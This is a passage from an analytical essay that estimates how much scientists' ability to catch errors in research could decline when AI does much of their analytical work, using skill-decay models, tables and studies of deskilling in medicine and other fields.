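- Φ(0.84 − 1) = Φ(−0.16) = 44 percent

Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The smaller loss nearly doubles the share of errors the scientist misses, from 20 percent to 37 percent, and the larger loss raises it to 56 percent.

This calculation treats two different standard deviations as equal. Studies of skill decay give effect sizes in standard deviations between people, but the bell curve here uses the standard deviation between errors. If scientists differ half as much as errors do, a fall of one standard deviation between people moves them half a standard deviation along the curve, and they still catch 63 percent of errors. If scientists differ twice as much as errors do, they catch 12 percent.

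Researchers could test this conversion without waiting for skills to fade by giving many scientists the same set of papers with planted errors. If the average scientist catches 80 percent of the errors and someone one standard deviation below average catches about 44 percent, the conversion holds. If the weaker scientist catches 63 percent, the conversion exaggerates the effect of lost skill.

The Polish colonoscopy study, one of the few with detection rates from both before and after, shows how uncertain the conversion is. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 0.19 standard deviations on the bell curve. But many patients had no adenoma to find. If half had one, the doctors went from finding 57 percent of these cases to 45 percent, a drop of 0.30. If 40 percent had one, the drop was 0.40. We also can't tell from the published averages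 how widely individual doctors differed, so they aren't enough to determine whether the scales correspond.

Estimating missed errors from the practice model also requires knowing how much skill training originally added. Tatel found an average accuracy gain of 1.49 standard deviations, mostly after short courses. Years of scientific training could easily add more, so the table also includes estimates for a gain of 3 standard deviations.

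| Cut in practice | Skill retained | Errors caught if training added 1.49 SD | Errors caught if it added 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 78% | 76% |
| 90% | 66% | 66% | 48% |
| 99% | 16% | 37% | 6% |
| Never trained | 0% | 28% | 2% |

Readers can use the last row to choose between the columns. If people with no training in a field catch about a quarter of the errors in its papers, the smaller gain is more realistic. If they catch almost none, the larger gain is more realistic, and losing practice does much more harm. Typos and impossible percentages probably belong in the first column. Flaws in an economics paper's identification strategy, its argument that a correlation reveals a cause, probably belong in the second.

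Eighty percent may also be too high a starting point, given that the *BMJ* reviewers missed most of the major errors. Someone who starts by catching 30 percent of errors would catch 15 percent after losing half a standard deviation. That 15-point drop is smaller than the drop from 80 to 63, but it halves the number of errors found. A scientist who has become less able to tell good results from bad could also keep catching 80 percent of errors by wrongly rejecting more good results.

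### Reasons to expect slower or faster loss

For an experienced scientist working in a familiar field, a half-life of 18 to 36 months seems more plausible than one of 6.5 months, because such a person has practised for years and the people in Tatel's meta-analysis mostly had not. In the ACT-R calculation for experienced endoscopists, stopping completely for a year removed 27 percent of the accumulated practice effect. A 36-month half-life predicts a 21 percent loss over a year, and an 18-month half-life predicts 37 percent. This is only a loose check, because the ACT-R loss and the half-life losses aren't in the same units. Someone who learned a technique for one paper should fall nearer the fast end.

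However, expertise might protect scientists less than it seems to. The accountants whose software had done their routine tasks for a decade were experienced too. Suspicious results also tend to require unusual analyses that even experts seldom run.

Quick relearning makes the loss less serious. In the practice model, returning to normal practice restores half of the missing skill within two months, even in the slow case. But few scientists would relearn a method to check a result that looks fine, so quick relearning does little about the errors they fail to notice.

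AI could even increase the amount of checking scientists do. Those who once assessed five analyses a month might now assess 50, and some would get better at it. Margondai and colleagues note that meta-analytic evidence on earlier technologies weighs against the fear of deskilling. But more output doesn't guarantee more practice. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that AI can produce a derivation or a simulation within moments, while establishing whether it is reliable may require reading the sources, reproducing the result or running an experiment. If scientists assess 50 analyses in the hours they used to spend on five, each gets a tenth of the attention, and they may check only whether the answer looks reasonable.

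That kind of passive review is the main reason to expect faster loss. *Brainrot* (2026), a discussion of deskilling as an AI risk, describes research in which people with AI assistants were worse at reading and debugging code, especially when they used the assistant passively. This finding is about learning, so it supports the worry about doctoral students more directly than the worry about their supervisors. Surveys that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking add little. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes in its review of this literature that studies that measure people only once don't establish a decline. The link might instead exist because people who find analysis difficult use AI more.

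A scientist can also get worse at checking work without forgetting anything, because the field's methods change. Suppose a field replaces 10 percent of its methods every year. After five years, the scientist will have learned by hand only 59 percent of the methods in use. If the scientist also retains 66 percent of the old skill, they have 0.59 × 0.66, or 39 percent, of the skill needed to check current work. AI adds to this problem by making it easy to use methods from other fields. *Managing Verification Debt* warns that AI can take researchers beyond their own expertise, where they never had the skills to check the work.

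*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a decline in checking skills among hospital staff who use an AI tool to plan radiation treatment for cancer. The staff described "rusty intuitions" that turned into noticeable declines in planning by hand and in checking the quality of plans. The evidence is their own accounts and an informal exercise in which a couple of planners made a plan without AI, so it can't show how fast these skills declined.

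The same staff also practised through a weekly bet, started by one physicist, in which the team predicted the tool's output before running it and whoever came closest won a coffee. Each prediction takes only minutes. If the practice model is roughly right, a habit like this would help most in a group that has handed nearly all its work to the tool. Going from 1 percent of normal practice to 10 percent would raise the final level of skill from 16 to 66 percent, provided that guessing the answer exercises the same skill as working it out.
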